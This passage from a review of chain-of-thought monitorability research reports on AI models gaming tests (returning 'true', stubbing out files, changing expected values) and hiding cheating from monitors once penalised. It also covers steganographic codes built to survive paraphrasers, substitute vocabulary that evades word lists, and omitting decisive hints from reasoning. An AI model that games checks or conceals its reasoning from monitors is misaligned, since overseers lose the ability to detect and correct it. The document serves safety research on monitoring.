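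This gives the model no reason to avoid odd wording that the paraphraser can interpret. But if the model writes an intermediate result in a private shorthand that the paraphraser cannot interpret, the paraphraser may garble it or leave it out, and the model then starts the next segment without a result it needs. Clearer attempts at the same problem will score higher on average, so training will favour them. Schulz expects this pressure to keep the reasoning in a form that the paraphraser can understand.

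A code that gets through the paraphraser can still earn reward. In an invented example, a model solves a task 60% of the time, or 80% of the time if an earlier segment passes along one hidden bit. Without a paraphraser, the bit adds 20 percentage points. If the paraphraser erases the bit nine times out of ten, and the model still succeeds 60% of the time without it, the overall success rate is 62%. The bit now adds only 2 points, but training can reinforce a small advantage if it is consistent. If the model happens on a variant of the code that survives three times out of ten, that variant adds 6 points, and training will reinforce it more strongly.

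Training therefore selects for codes that the paraphraser misses. These codes are likely to use features that a careful paraphraser has to preserve, such as the order in which a model discusses two possible repairs to a program. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a paraphraser that goes further and scrambles everything that has no clear meaning to humans. For example, it could replace a 20-digit number with a random one if the number did not clearly come from anything else in the context.

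### Rewording by segment or all at once

The software could paraphrase the whole chain once, after the model finishes reasoning and before it answers, rather than stopping the model after each segment. This takes less computation and doesn't interrupt the model's reasoning, but it gives much weaker protection. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the model could reason in a secret code throughout and then state the result in plain language. The paraphraser would remove the coded steps only after the model had used them, and it would preserve the conclusion.

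For instance, suppose a hidden calculation takes 40 steps, each of which depends on the previous result. If the paraphraser works only at the end, the model can do all 40 steps in the original text and finish with "The second option looks better." If the paraphraser rewrites the text after every 4 steps, it does so nine times before the calculation is finished, and each time the current result must either survive rewording or appear in plain words. Roger and Greenblatt's estimate of a few bits per kilobyte suggests that a small result might survive rewording but a large one would not.

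Shorter segments are therefore safer, but a fragment may be hard to paraphrase. A line such as "no, the other one" has no clear meaning without the text before it, so the paraphraser needs the earlier reasoning as context even if it rewrites only the newest part. In 2025, Biddulph suggested an extreme version, in which another model paraphrases each sentence as the reasoning model writes it and replaces any sentence that is ambiguous, ungrammatical or nonsensical with a dummy string such as "REMOVED". Biddulph was responding to an OpenAI model whose reasoning had begun to drop words like "the" and "is". The text was still mostly coherent, but Biddulph saw it as a possible precursor to steganography. The dummy string makes the pressure against private language more direct, because the paraphraser can no longer pass along a strange phrase by copying it. However, the paraphraser could also delete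 a rough note that was sound.

Schulz describes another design, which Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in 2024. It paraphrases the whole chain of thought and splits the work between two models. The first model, the "mind", reads the question and writes the chain of thought, which a frozen paraphraser then rewords in several ways. The second model, the "mask", reads the question and one of these paraphrases, then writes the answer. Training updates both the mind and the mask based on how good the answer is. Because the mask receives only one of the paraphrases, the mind cannot rely on any particular wording reaching the mask.

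The split between the mind, which writes the reasoning, and the mask, which writes the answer, is meant to solve a separate problem. If one model writes both, training the answer to look good also changes weights that help to write the reasoning, so the reasoning may begin to look good too. With separate weights, training can make the mask more tactful while the mind's reasoning stays blunt. Some pressure remains because the mind's reward still depends on the answer. If frank reasoning leads to frank answers and a grader scores them poorly, training will make the mind's reasoning less frank. Paraphrasing the whole chain at once also lets the mind use a code while it is still reasoning, so a paraphraser that works segment by segment would make the design stronger.

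### The case for the proposal

Schulz divides encoded reasoning into three kinds: linguistic drift, steganography and alien reasoning. Paraphrasing during training is most promising against linguistic drift, where a reader can tell that something in the text is unclear and would understand it if the model spelled it out. A paraphraser has the same difficulty as the reader, and its failures during training lower the model's reward. In steganography, the reader notices nothing unusual, but a paraphraser may help without detecting the code, because it changes incidental wording whether or not that wording hides anything. Alien reasoning relies on concepts so foreign that no translation would make them easy to understand. Paraphrasing probably helps least with this kind, since a paraphraser can rearrange a sentence about an unfamiliar concept and keep the concept.

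Paraphrasing also avoids the need to decide which thoughts are good or bad. The obvious way to keep reasoning legible is to grade it. Schulz notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its models to keep to one language in their reasoning, and that Biddulph proposed penalising steps that do not follow logically from earlier ones. But once a monitor's score affects the reward, the model can earn more by hiding whatever the monitor penalises.

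A paraphraser rewords the reasoning without judging it. If a coding agent writes that it will change the expected value in a test because it can't find the bug, the paraphraser should return the same plan in other words. The agent can then carry out the plan and earn the same reward. Paraphrasing therefore doesn't stop the cheating, but it also gives the agent no reason to stop mentioning it. In that respect the proposal is consistent with OpenAI's reason for leaving o1's reasoning alone, although rewording does change the text that the model goes on to use.

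The paraphraser must still separate a passage's meaning from its incidental details, and mistakes in doing so may affect oversight. Sheffield and colleagues note that a paraphraser could remove a true statement that a model included but did not need for its reasoning. They suggest that people sometimes read the original as well. Keeping both versions is easy, and a monitor can compare them.

### Cost and lost accuracy

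Rewording makes a model slower and more expensive to run. A transformer stores the results its layers have computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reuses them for each new token. When the software replaces some of the text, the stored results for that text and everything after it no longer apply. The model must wait for the paraphraser to write the new version and then process it. The software cannot keep the old cache, because it holds information about the original wording and would let a code in that wording bypass the paraphraser.

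The computation paraphrasing requires depends heavily on how much text the paraphraser rewrites each time. If a chain has 20 segments of 500 tokens each and paraphrases are as long as the originals, a paraphraser that rewrites only the newest segment writes 10,000 tokens in all, as many as the reasoning model. One that rewrites the whole chain so far after every segment writes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens. Rewriting everything could disrupt patterns that run across several segments, but the first segment would be reworded 20 times, and small losses of meaning could add up.

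Rewording may also reduce accuracy. Sheffield and colleagues report that it can moderately reduce the performance of models that have not been trained to handle it, for example by removing words that express doubt. Training with the paraphraser partly addresses this, because the model can learn to write things that keep their meaning when reworded, such as "I have not checked this" instead of "maybe". Developers could also reserve rewording for cases where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and Sheffield and colleagues mention important security applications and models that serve as trusted monitors of other models. Selective rewording makes sense once a model is in use, but it is harder to do during training, because a code that the model learns in attempts without the paraphraser will remain when the paraphraser returns.

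Two related ideas in Schulz's roadmap would keep the original text and use a frozen model differently. The first, Schulz's own, is called trusted key-value caching. The model in training writes every token, but a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning computes the cache it uses to refer back to earlier text. That cache doesn't include new meanings that the trained model has attached to old words. The two models run side by side, so this requires more computation but doesn't slow the writing much. The trained model can still use a code if it can decipher it from the tokens while working at a single position.

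In the second idea, Biddulph's incremental steering, the model in training starts a chain of thought and a frozen model takes over at a random point. Training reinforces only the last step before the handover, so a step can earn reward only if it helps a model that has never learned any private code. This condition is stricter than getting through a paraphraser, because the frozen model has to finish the task and not just restate the text. The method may also hold back learning, since the model in training gets no credit for ideas the frozen model can't use.

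### The weak paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt described a conflict between using a paraphraser too weak to pass on a code and using one strong enough to preserve the text. The same conflict applies to training. Sheffield and colleagues also raise it but do not resolve it. They add that a capable paraphraser, such as a copy of the model developers are worried about, might be misaligned and cooperate with the original.

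Paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training can partly make up for a weak paraphraser, which paraphrasing only during use cannot do. If a model has already learned to reason in a dense private notation, a weak paraphraser can only copy the notation or ruin it. A model trained with the weak paraphraser from the beginning learns to write reasoning that the paraphraser can restate. This preserves the meaning but limits the model's ability. If the best solution to a problem requires ideas that the paraphraser cannot restate, the model will not be able to build on them from one segment to the next.

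The seriousness of this problem depends on the gap in capability between the paraphraser and the model being trained. A paraphraser can restate a line of a proof that it could not have found itself, so a modest gap may be harmless. But the gap will widen over a long period of training, and developers will periodically have to replace the paraphraser with a stronger model that they trust as much.

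### Euphemisms that survive

Some hidden meanings are attached to ideas instead of words, so paraphrasing doesn't remove them. If an agent writes "bring the test up to date" when it means "make the test accept the wrong answer", a faithful paraphraser will return "update the test", which sounds just as innocent. In principle, a model could do all its reasoning this way. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model for which "good" secretly means "bad", but add that it sounds difficult for a model to stumble upon a very sophisticated system of this kind.

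There is a good argument for their view when the hidden reasoning is long. Suppose an agent wants to plant a security flaw that it has yet to invent, while appearing to write ordinary code. Each sentence of its reasoning has to be a sensible next step in the visible work and also convey the right next step in the hidden work. The agent can't match the two chains line by line in advance, because it is reasoning in order to find them. Without a paraphraser, it can encode the hidden step in the wording of the visible sentence. A paraphraser changes that wording, so the agent can encode the step only in its choice of visible ideas, and few of those would look natural.

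The argument does not apply to a single decision, because one euphemism is enough to stand for "cheat here". A monitor can catch the euphemism only by comparing the words with what the agent then does. The proposal does at least give the model no new reason to be evasive. Euphemisms help the model when plain speech lowers its reward, and a faithful paraphraser does not penalise plain speech.

Paraphrasing has even less effect on a disposition that needs no message. If a model always puts too little effort into a certain kind of research, it can write reasonable steps that lead nowhere, and every paraphrase of them will be equally reasonable. Paraphrasing also can't rule out a code that the model uses only on rare, important occasions. Sheffield and colleagues are more hopeful about sabotage that a model spreads over many tasks, if it has to think carefully each time. Developers could run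 some of the tasks both with and without the paraphraser and look for substantial differences in the results.

### Adapting to a known paraphraser

The most serious weakness of paraphrasing during training is that the model may make millions of attempts against a paraphraser that never changes, while training keeps selecting for codes that survive paraphrasing. Schulz acknowledges this and cites an experiment in which two models learned to get hidden messages past a paraphraser when researchers trained them to. Ordinary training would apply less pressure, because it rewards a code only to the extent that the code helps with the task.

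In reply, Schulz proposes training the model without the paraphraser and adding it only when the model is in use, so that the model has no opportunity to adapt to it. If the model performs as well with the paraphraser as without it, that is some evidence that it isn't relying on encoded reasoning. If encoded reasoning does appear, developers could train with one paraphraser and then switch to one that is as different as possible, in the hope that codes that survive the first will fail with the second.

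Holding the paraphraser back in this way gives developers better evidence, but it does not prevent the model from drifting during training, and they find out only at the end. The result can also be hard to interpret. Unchanged performance is fairly good evidence that the model does not need a code for the tasks in the test, but a drop could mean that the paraphraser broke a code, lost some of the plain meaning, or wrote in a style the model was not used to. Developers could make a drop easier to interpret by running the same paraphraser on a version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which presumably has no code.

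Switching to a different paraphraser after training is a sensible precaution against codes that exploit one paraphraser's habits, such as a tendency to leave certain words alone. It is less useful against codes that rely on the order of points or the choice of examples, because any two good paraphrasers will preserve much the same content. Testing a model with the second paraphraser is most informative the first time. If developers change the training after each failure and retest until the model passes, they will be selecting for models that can get past both paraphrasers.

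## Spring and summer 2025: Monitors catch cheating, and training against them hides it

The proposal to paraphrase reasoning was a precaution against codes that nobody had yet found in a production model. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published evidence of a simpler problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A model in training wrote openly about cheating. When the researchers penalised it for writing about cheating, it stopped doing so, but much of the cheating continued.

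### Cheating in plain English

The monitored model was an unreleased reasoning model learning to solve coding tasks by reinforcement learning. The monitor was GPT-4o, an ordinary language model that doesn't produce a long chain of thought as reasoning models do. The monitored model's reasoning often stated its plans outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

Some of the cheats were crude. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* recounts a task that called for a complicated function. The tests checked only whether the function reported success, so the agent wrote just "return true". In another case, it used a command that ends a program early and reports success. In its most laborious cheat, the agent built an empty imitation of Pandas, a widely used data analysis library, then replaced 19 project files with stand-ins that did nothing, until all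 the tests passed.

The code alone may have an innocent explanation, as with the invented postage program, but a written plan to cheat rules that out. This helps explain why the monitor did much better when it could also read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions, and why a less capable model could oversee a more capable one.

The monitor was also useful to the developers. Two of the cheats spread to nearly all the training environments (the tasks and the automatic checks that score them), and the researchers had to repair the checks by hand. A trick that works on any task can spread because each success makes the model more likely to use it on the next task.

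### When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward

Repairing checks by hand is slow. An obvious shortcut, which Baker and colleagues tried, is to lower the agent's reward whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, the penalty improved the results somewhat, but the agent still cheated a significant amount and its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating to the monitor, which the researchers call obfuscation.

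The headline is a little stronger than the finding, since the penalty did some good. Schulz likewise reads the experiment as showing that training against a monitor can raise performance and suppress some unwanted behaviour. But the developers can no longer use the monitor to measure how much of that behaviour was suppressed, because flags become rarer whether an agent stops cheating or only stops mentioning it.

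A simple calculation explains how the penalty can have both effects. Let *y* be the agent's finished work and *z* its reasoning. The reward is

R = r(y) − λ · m(z),

where *r* is the score from the automatic check, *m* is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose that λ is 1 and that the agent faces a hard problem, which it can solve honestly only one time in five. The figures below are invented.

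| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts at first | Passes the check | Flagged by the monitor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Cheating, with the plan written out | 49% | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Cheating, with no mention of it | 1% | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating get a reward of 1 and honest work gets 0.20. Training would make cheating more common, but it would not favor silent cheating over open cheating. With the penalty, training proceeds as follows.

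1. The average reward over all attempts is about 0.16. Open cheating falls below it, so training makes open cheating rarer.
2. Honest work is slightly above the average and silent cheating is far above it, so both become more common.
3. Honest work gains more at first, because the agent does it so much more often. In a simple model, the change in a behaviour's share is proportional to that share multiplied by its lead over the average. Honest work then picks up about three quarters of what open cheating loses. To the developers, the penalty appears to be working.
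4. Silent cheating keeps growing and raises the average. Once it is more than one seventh as common as open cheating, the average exceeds 0.20, and training begins to discourage honest work too.
5. Silent cheating eventually takes over, and the monitor flags one attempt in ten.

The outcome would be different if the agent never cheated silently, because training cannot reinforce what the agent doesn't try. It would also be different if honest work succeeded more than 90% of the time. A penalty on visible bad intent is therefore most likely to backfire on problems that are too hard for the agent to solve honestly but easy to cheat on without thinking aloud, for example by adding "return true" to a file.

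Anwar, Bakker and colleagues later observed this course of events in a small model with 7 billion weights (*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, 2026). The model wrote short Python programs and could see two of the three tests that defined a correct solution. The researchers rewarded it for passing those two, so it could write code that handled only those cases. They used the third test to tell such programs from real solutions. The monitor read the problem and the reasoning, and the model received more reward when the monitor judged its solution genuine.

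For roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, the model cheated less. Then it went back to cheating, and the monitor no longer detected it. These results are averages over three runs. The researchers had first trained the model lightly on examples of cheating so that it would try both approaches, so the experiment is better evidence about how obfuscation develops than about how often it would arise unprompted.

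Readers got no warning from the resulting reasoning. Anwar and colleagues had another language model rate how easily an unaided person could follow it, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average was 4.000. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the same setting and selected a version that hid its cheating well. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. Further training to make the reasoning more informative restored some of the monitor's ability to catch it.

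The same team found that in two other settings, the model's reasoning began to look genuine while its output cheated, even when the reward depended only on results. One setting used mathematics problems, and in the other the model translated mathematical statements into a formal language. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made this worse. Monitoring can therefore fail even if developers never train against the monitor.

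### Penalised words and what replaced them

An agent that stops writing about a cheat may no longer need to write about it, or it may still be writing about it in terms the monitor doesn't recognize. In June 2025, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues pointed out in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that Baker and colleagues had not shown which was happening. The difference matters because paraphrasing can disrupt a code but can't restore a thought that the model never wrote down.

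Skaf and colleagues chose tasks that models do much better when they write out their steps, and penalised the words those steps would normally use. Their monitor was only a list of forbidden strings. The model earned reward for a correct answer and lost some for each forbidden string in its reasoning. In two of the tasks, the researchers also penalised very short responses, because a model could otherwise avoid the forbidden words by not reasoning at all.

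The first task was to multiply two numbers, and the list initially contained only the usual multiplication sign. The model, which had 3 billion weights, switched to another way of expressing multiplication. The researchers extended the list to seven entries and then to about 70, collected with a language model's help. Each time, the model found an expression not on the list. The replacements were still obviously related to multiplication, so a person would have understood them immediately.

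In the second task, the model reads which side a coin starts on and whether each flip landed on the same side as before or the other one. It has to work out the final side. This time the researchers penalised the names of the two sides and their abbreviations. In a successful run, the model used two substitutes unrelated in meaning to the original words and answered correctly 98% of the time.

To test whether the model was using these substitutes, the researchers wrote the beginning of its reasoning themselves on 320 problems. A neutral opening left accuracy at 98%. When the opening stated, in the model's own code, that the coin was on a particular side after the first flip, accuracy fell to 55% or 56%, depending on the side. That is close to the roughly 50% expected if the model relied on the statement, which is true in about half of the problems and reverses every later step in the rest.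 So the model was still writing out the calculation, without the forbidden words.

The third task used stories about characters with different beliefs about the same events. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, had to answer questions such as where one character expects another to look for a briefcase. Training penalized it for using the characters' names. At first it almost stopped using them, and its answers got worse. Then it found other ways to refer to the characters and its answers recovered, though it never stopped using names entirely.

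The researchers also tested the model on stories with names that had never appeared in training. The model began avoiding many of those names too, almost as soon as the penalties started, so it had learned something more general than a list of replacements. Skaf and colleagues worry that a developer who penalises something trivial, such as swearing, might teach a model to conceal more serious things. Their experiment makes this conceivable but does not test it, because people's names are a much more clearly defined category than thoughts a developer might object to.

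These models found their own substitutes under pressure from the reward, unlike Roger and Greenblatt's model, which had been taught to use 18 opening remarks as a code. But they needed favourable conditions. In the coin task, only one of three final runs succeeded, despite careful tuning and a schedule that let the model learn the task before the penalties began. The model learned faster and more reliably when the prompt gave it a code to use, or when the researchers added ready-made successful attempts to its training data. Skaf and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that current models struggle to discover such codes by trial and error.

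The study also counts reasoning as hidden if it gets past a list of strings, which is about the weakest monitor possible. Another language model would have recognized many of the substitutes. The coin task is the only one where the researchers checked whether the model relied on its code. Some of the passages they classify as encoded in the story task look more like confusion. In one, the model decides that a character's name in the question must be a typing error.

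A better monitor would not necessarily remove the problem. Schulz thinks that if a monitor penalises certain topics, the model may develop another vocabulary for them. If the monitor instead penalises everything that looks suspicious or hard to understand, Schulz expects training to push the model towards text that reads normally but hides its message, because the monitor would penalise the new vocabulary too. Schulz also cites tests by Emmons and colleagues in which models could evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it.

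### The joint statement of July 2025

Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025. Its 41 authors signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, and Baker was one of the senior authors. Roger, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, who had all worked on or suggested forms of paraphrasing, also signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two well-known AI researchers, endorsed it.

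The paper argues for monitoring on the grounds that hard tasks require models to write out their reasoning and that models tend to do so even when they don't have to. Neither fact guarantees that the text stays readable. A model could keep using the text as working memory but stop writing in plain words, as the coin-flipping model did on a tiny scale. Korbak and colleagues add that even on a hard task, the visible part of the reasoning might be harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

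They think that many of the most serious harms would require long reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. They consider it an open question whether the worst harms always require it. As people routinely entrust models with more important tasks, a single careless or hostile action could do great damage without much reasoning.

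Models' tendency to think out loud has already helped developers. Models have written that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website, which exposes a prompt injection (an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads). Reasoning can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested or is repeating a memorised answer, either of which can make an evaluation misleading. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this reasoning is visible because models need to think out loud and how much because they merely tend to.

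The experiments of that spring partly answer this question. An agent can type "return true" without first writing "Let's hack", so the penalty in OpenAI's experiment probably removed text the agent didn't need. The model in the coin task did need its written steps, and it kept them in different words. The tendency to think aloud therefore seems to be a more fragile source of visibility than the need to do so.

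Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which this visibility could end:

- More reinforcement learning on results may let the language drift away from readable English.
- Developers may train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter, more logical, less offensive or consistent in style.
- Pressure on other things, such as the final answers, may affect the reasoning indirectly.
- New architectures may let models reason in streams of numbers instead of words.

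In a talk that autumn, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called the last of these probably the most worrying. It would also make paraphrasing irrelevant by leaving no text to reword.

The paper advises developers to create good measures of monitorability, publish the results in new models' system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. If a developer adopts an architecture whose reasoning can't be monitored, the system card should explain the decision. This advice is more cautious than the paper's reputation as a plea to leave reasoning alone might suggest.

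The paper sets no general rule against training the reasoning. For example, it says a developer might reasonably accept such training if it made a model's values much better and its reasoning only slightly less monitorable. The paper also makes no recommendation on whether to show reasoning to users. Showing it would let users report problems, but would also put developers under pressure to make the text presentable. Baker and colleagues give firmer advice, recommending against strong pressure on the chain of thought until researchers understand its effects better.

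Developers have partly followed the advice on publishing. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by October 2026. They looked for five indicators, including how readable the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. No company had reported all five, but each was reported by at least one. The companies mostly used private tests that differed from one another, which makes their results hard to check or compare.

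Publishing a bad result also does not oblige a company to act on it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors, and released it anyway. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper.

### The price of leaving reasoning alone

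The experiments and the statement led to a widely shared working position that developers should read the chain of thought but keep it out of the reward. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent, and the monitor remains an independent check on whether other safety training has worked. However, developers cannot use their clearest evidence of misbehaviour to correct it, so training may reward an agent for cheating even after they have read its plan to cheat.

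They have other options, but each has drawbacks. One is to repair the flawed check, as OpenAI did by hand. This requires someone to work out what the check should have tested, which is hardest for the tasks where people most need help from AI. It can also favour kinds of cheating that the monitor misses, because nobody repairs the checks that allow them.

Developers could instead discard flagged attempts from the training data without penalising them. In the invented example, this removes most of the open cheating, but silent cheating that gets past the monitor still earns a reward of 1 and honest work still earns 0.20, so training would continue to favour silent cheating. Discarding attempts because of their reasoning therefore also puts pressure on the reasoning.

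A monitor that reads only the actions avoids this. Suppose it catches half of all cheating, whether or not the agent wrote about it. Both kinds of cheating then earn 0.50, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. Cheating still earns more than honest work, but with a penalty twice as large, it would earn nothing on average and honest work would earn more. Such a penalty also hits honest edits that look suspicious, and it rewards cheats that look like honest edits. The developer therefore gives up some ability to detect cheating from the actions in order to keep detecting it from the reasoning.

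Some developers will also want to train a model's reasoning for purposes unrelated to cheating. Schulz mentions that companies may want to show users presentable reasoning, and may face legal pressure to hide incriminating passages. Korbak and colleagues think training the reasoning could help people supervise work whose results are hard to judge. They find it plausible, though far from clear, that such training could substantially improve a model's behaviour. An unconditional promise not to train the reasoning would rule out these uses before anyone had tested them.

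The main reason to forgo a penalty is that its failure is hard to detect, because the number of flags falls whether or not it works. A successful penalty brings what Baker and colleagues describe as a small improvement in capabilities, but a failed one leaves the developer without a working monitor. The risk is easier to justify when the developer has a second dependable check, such as the hidden third test in the Python experiment, but most real work has none.

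The argument is weaker as a general rule about training. When Anwar and colleagues added a reward term that ties the reasoning more closely to the output, the model stayed monitorable in their Python and mathematics settings, even though the monitor's verdict still counted toward the reward. Their results without any monitor in the reward also show that keeping reasoning out of the reward does not guarantee that a model stays monitorable. Korbak and colleagues list how much pressure is tolerable, and what kind, among the open questions. Until researchers answer it, leaving reasoning alone is a sensible default.

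### Why paraphrasing seemed to fit, and how it still applies pressure

Paraphrasing during training looked compatible with this position because a faithful paraphraser rewords a plan to cheat without judging it. In the invented example, open and silent cheating would both earn a reward of 1, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding its plan. Developers could hope to counter drift towards a private language without affecting what the model discloses in its reasoning.

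Paraphrasing would probably not have helped in the Python experiment, however. The reasoning there was legible, so a reworded version would have kept its meaning, and the monitor would still have missed the cheating.

Training with a paraphraser also puts optimisation pressure on the reasoning, because it favours reasoning that the paraphraser can restate. This is similar to training for a consistent style, which Korbak and colleagues include among the direct forms of supervision that might make reasoning less faithful. With a paraphraser, though, nobody scores the style, and the model adopts it only because it leads to better results.

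Whether this pressure is harmless depends on whether the paraphraser treats all content alike. Many language models are trained to be polite and harmless, and such a model might reword "change the expected value so that the broken program passes" as "correct the test", or drop the sentence. If this made the agent fail at one in five of the cheats it plans openly, open cheating would earn 0.80 on average, while cheating without writing out the plan would still earn 1. Training would then teach the agent to leave such plans out of its reasoning, even though the reward didn't involve a monitor.

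Before training, developers could test for this bias by collecting reasoning that contains plans to cheat, having the paraphraser reword it, and running the same monitor on both versions. If the monitor flags the originals much more often, the paraphraser is softening the text. Developers would also have to check whether the agent can still act on the reworded plans, because a reworded plan can still be obvious to a monitor but lack the details needed to carry it out.

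A paraphraser might even make a direct penalty less risky on some tasks. In the coin experiment, one could reword the model's reasoning before the monitor read it. If the paraphraser were given the problem, it might recognize the model's substitute words and replace them with the ordinary ones, which would trigger the penalty again. If it didn't recognize them, it might scramble them, and the model would lose the calculation. It might also copy them unchanged, as it would an unfamiliar name, and the model could keep using them to avoid the penalty. In the first two cases, the model could no longer escape the penalty by changing its vocabulary. That would help only where the model has to write its steps down. An agent that can type "return true" without explanation would escape the penalty as easily as before.

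## 2025: What models leave out of their reasoning, and how much it matters

A model can leave whatever decided its answer out of its reasoning, even without using a code or being penalized for what it writes there. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, published in April 2025 by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often this happened in two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

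### Hints that go unmentioned

The method came from the 2023 tests with planted cues. The researchers added a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Some hints were neutral, such as invented metadata that listed the answer or a remark that a Stanford professor favoured (A). Others were more troubling. In one, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, given the answer, and left to decide whether to use it. The researchers then counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in the cases where the model had used it.

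Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Mentions were rarer on harder questions.

Anthropic then tried to raise the rates through training, on the theory that a model that learns to rely on its reasoning for hard problems will also include more of what matters in that reasoning. The researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the results. At first the model mentioned hints more often, with relative gains of 63% on MMLU (exam questions) and 41% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The rates then levelled off at 28% on MMLU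 and 20% on GPQA, and much more training didn't raise them.

The last experiment rewarded the model for cheating by following hints that now pointed to wrong answers. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up a justification instead. For example, when asked which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing to fish, a model might write at length about the dangers of fish and never mention the hint.

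This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience, where an agent in training wrote "Let's hack" before it cheated. The most likely explanation is that the cheats differ in difficulty. An agent that fakes a passing test in a software project has to find the test, work out what it checks and write something that satisfies it, while choosing the letter that a hint points to requires none of these steps. Anthropic listed as a limitation that none of its questions was hard enough to force the model to use its chain of thought.

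### How firm the percentages are

A model may also arrive at the hinted answer by chance, in which case its reasoning omits the hint because the model didn't use it. METR checked for this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), a reply to such findings, by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 GPQA questions twice, both times without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 (about 31%) right the second time.

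A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model is given 100 questions it previously got wrong, now with a hint to the correct answer. It would have answered about 31 correctly this time even without the hint. The hint changes its answer on 40 of the others, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those. The true rate of mentioning the hint is 50%, but a test that attributes all 71 new answers to the hint would give 28%. Anthropic's April study did correct for guesses spread evenly over all the options, but that correction is too small when a model has already ruled out one or two of them.

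The wording of the hint and the choice of judge matter even more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model, with no clear relation to model size. For R1 the figure was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young suggests this could be due to a possibly updated version of R1, a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement, and more explicit hints. For example, Young's hint about unauthorised access told the model to use the information, while Anthropic's left the choice open.

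Two ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The gap was largest for cases where the hint involved a professor. A method that began by searching for telltale phrases accepted 97.3% of those cases, because it counted almost any mention of the professor. A judge model that had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint accepted only 53.9%. The looser standard may be good enough for monitoring, where any mention can be followed up, but it isn't good enough for finding out why the model answered as it did.

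There is therefore no single figure for how often reasoning models leave out a hint. The omissions are well established, because even the model that mentioned hints most often in Young's test left out about one in ten.

### The case against reasoning as explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, an Oxford-led 2025 paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, drew the broadest conclusion from results like these. They set three conditions for trusting an explanation. Its steps must be sound. The conclusion must depend on those steps; a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The explanation must also disclose all the relevant causes, though not every internal computation.

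The best evidence in the paper comes from cases where nobody planted a hint. In one, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. It got the right perimeter, so it must have corrected the error without writing the correction down. In another case, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the digits and carrying the one.

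Barez and colleagues attribute such gaps to the transformer architecture. To divide 24 by 3, a transformer may recall the result, recognise 24 as a multiple of 8 and carry out a division, all at the same time. The written reasoning tends to describe only one of these processes. If this is right, a model with no tendency to deceive could still give a misleading account of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mostly from small models.

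They also tried to estimate how many researchers accept the written reasoning as accurate. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers that mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify them. By its count, 24.4% presented the written reasoning as making their own system interpretable. The share was higher in two fields where mistakes can be dangerous, medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous vehicles (17 of 27). They also classified 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83%. The instructions to GPT-4o began with the assertion that chains of thought are not interpretable and that some papers "still" claim otherwise, which may have influenced the count. The survey is about what researchers believe and doesn't measure how often the reasoning misleads them.

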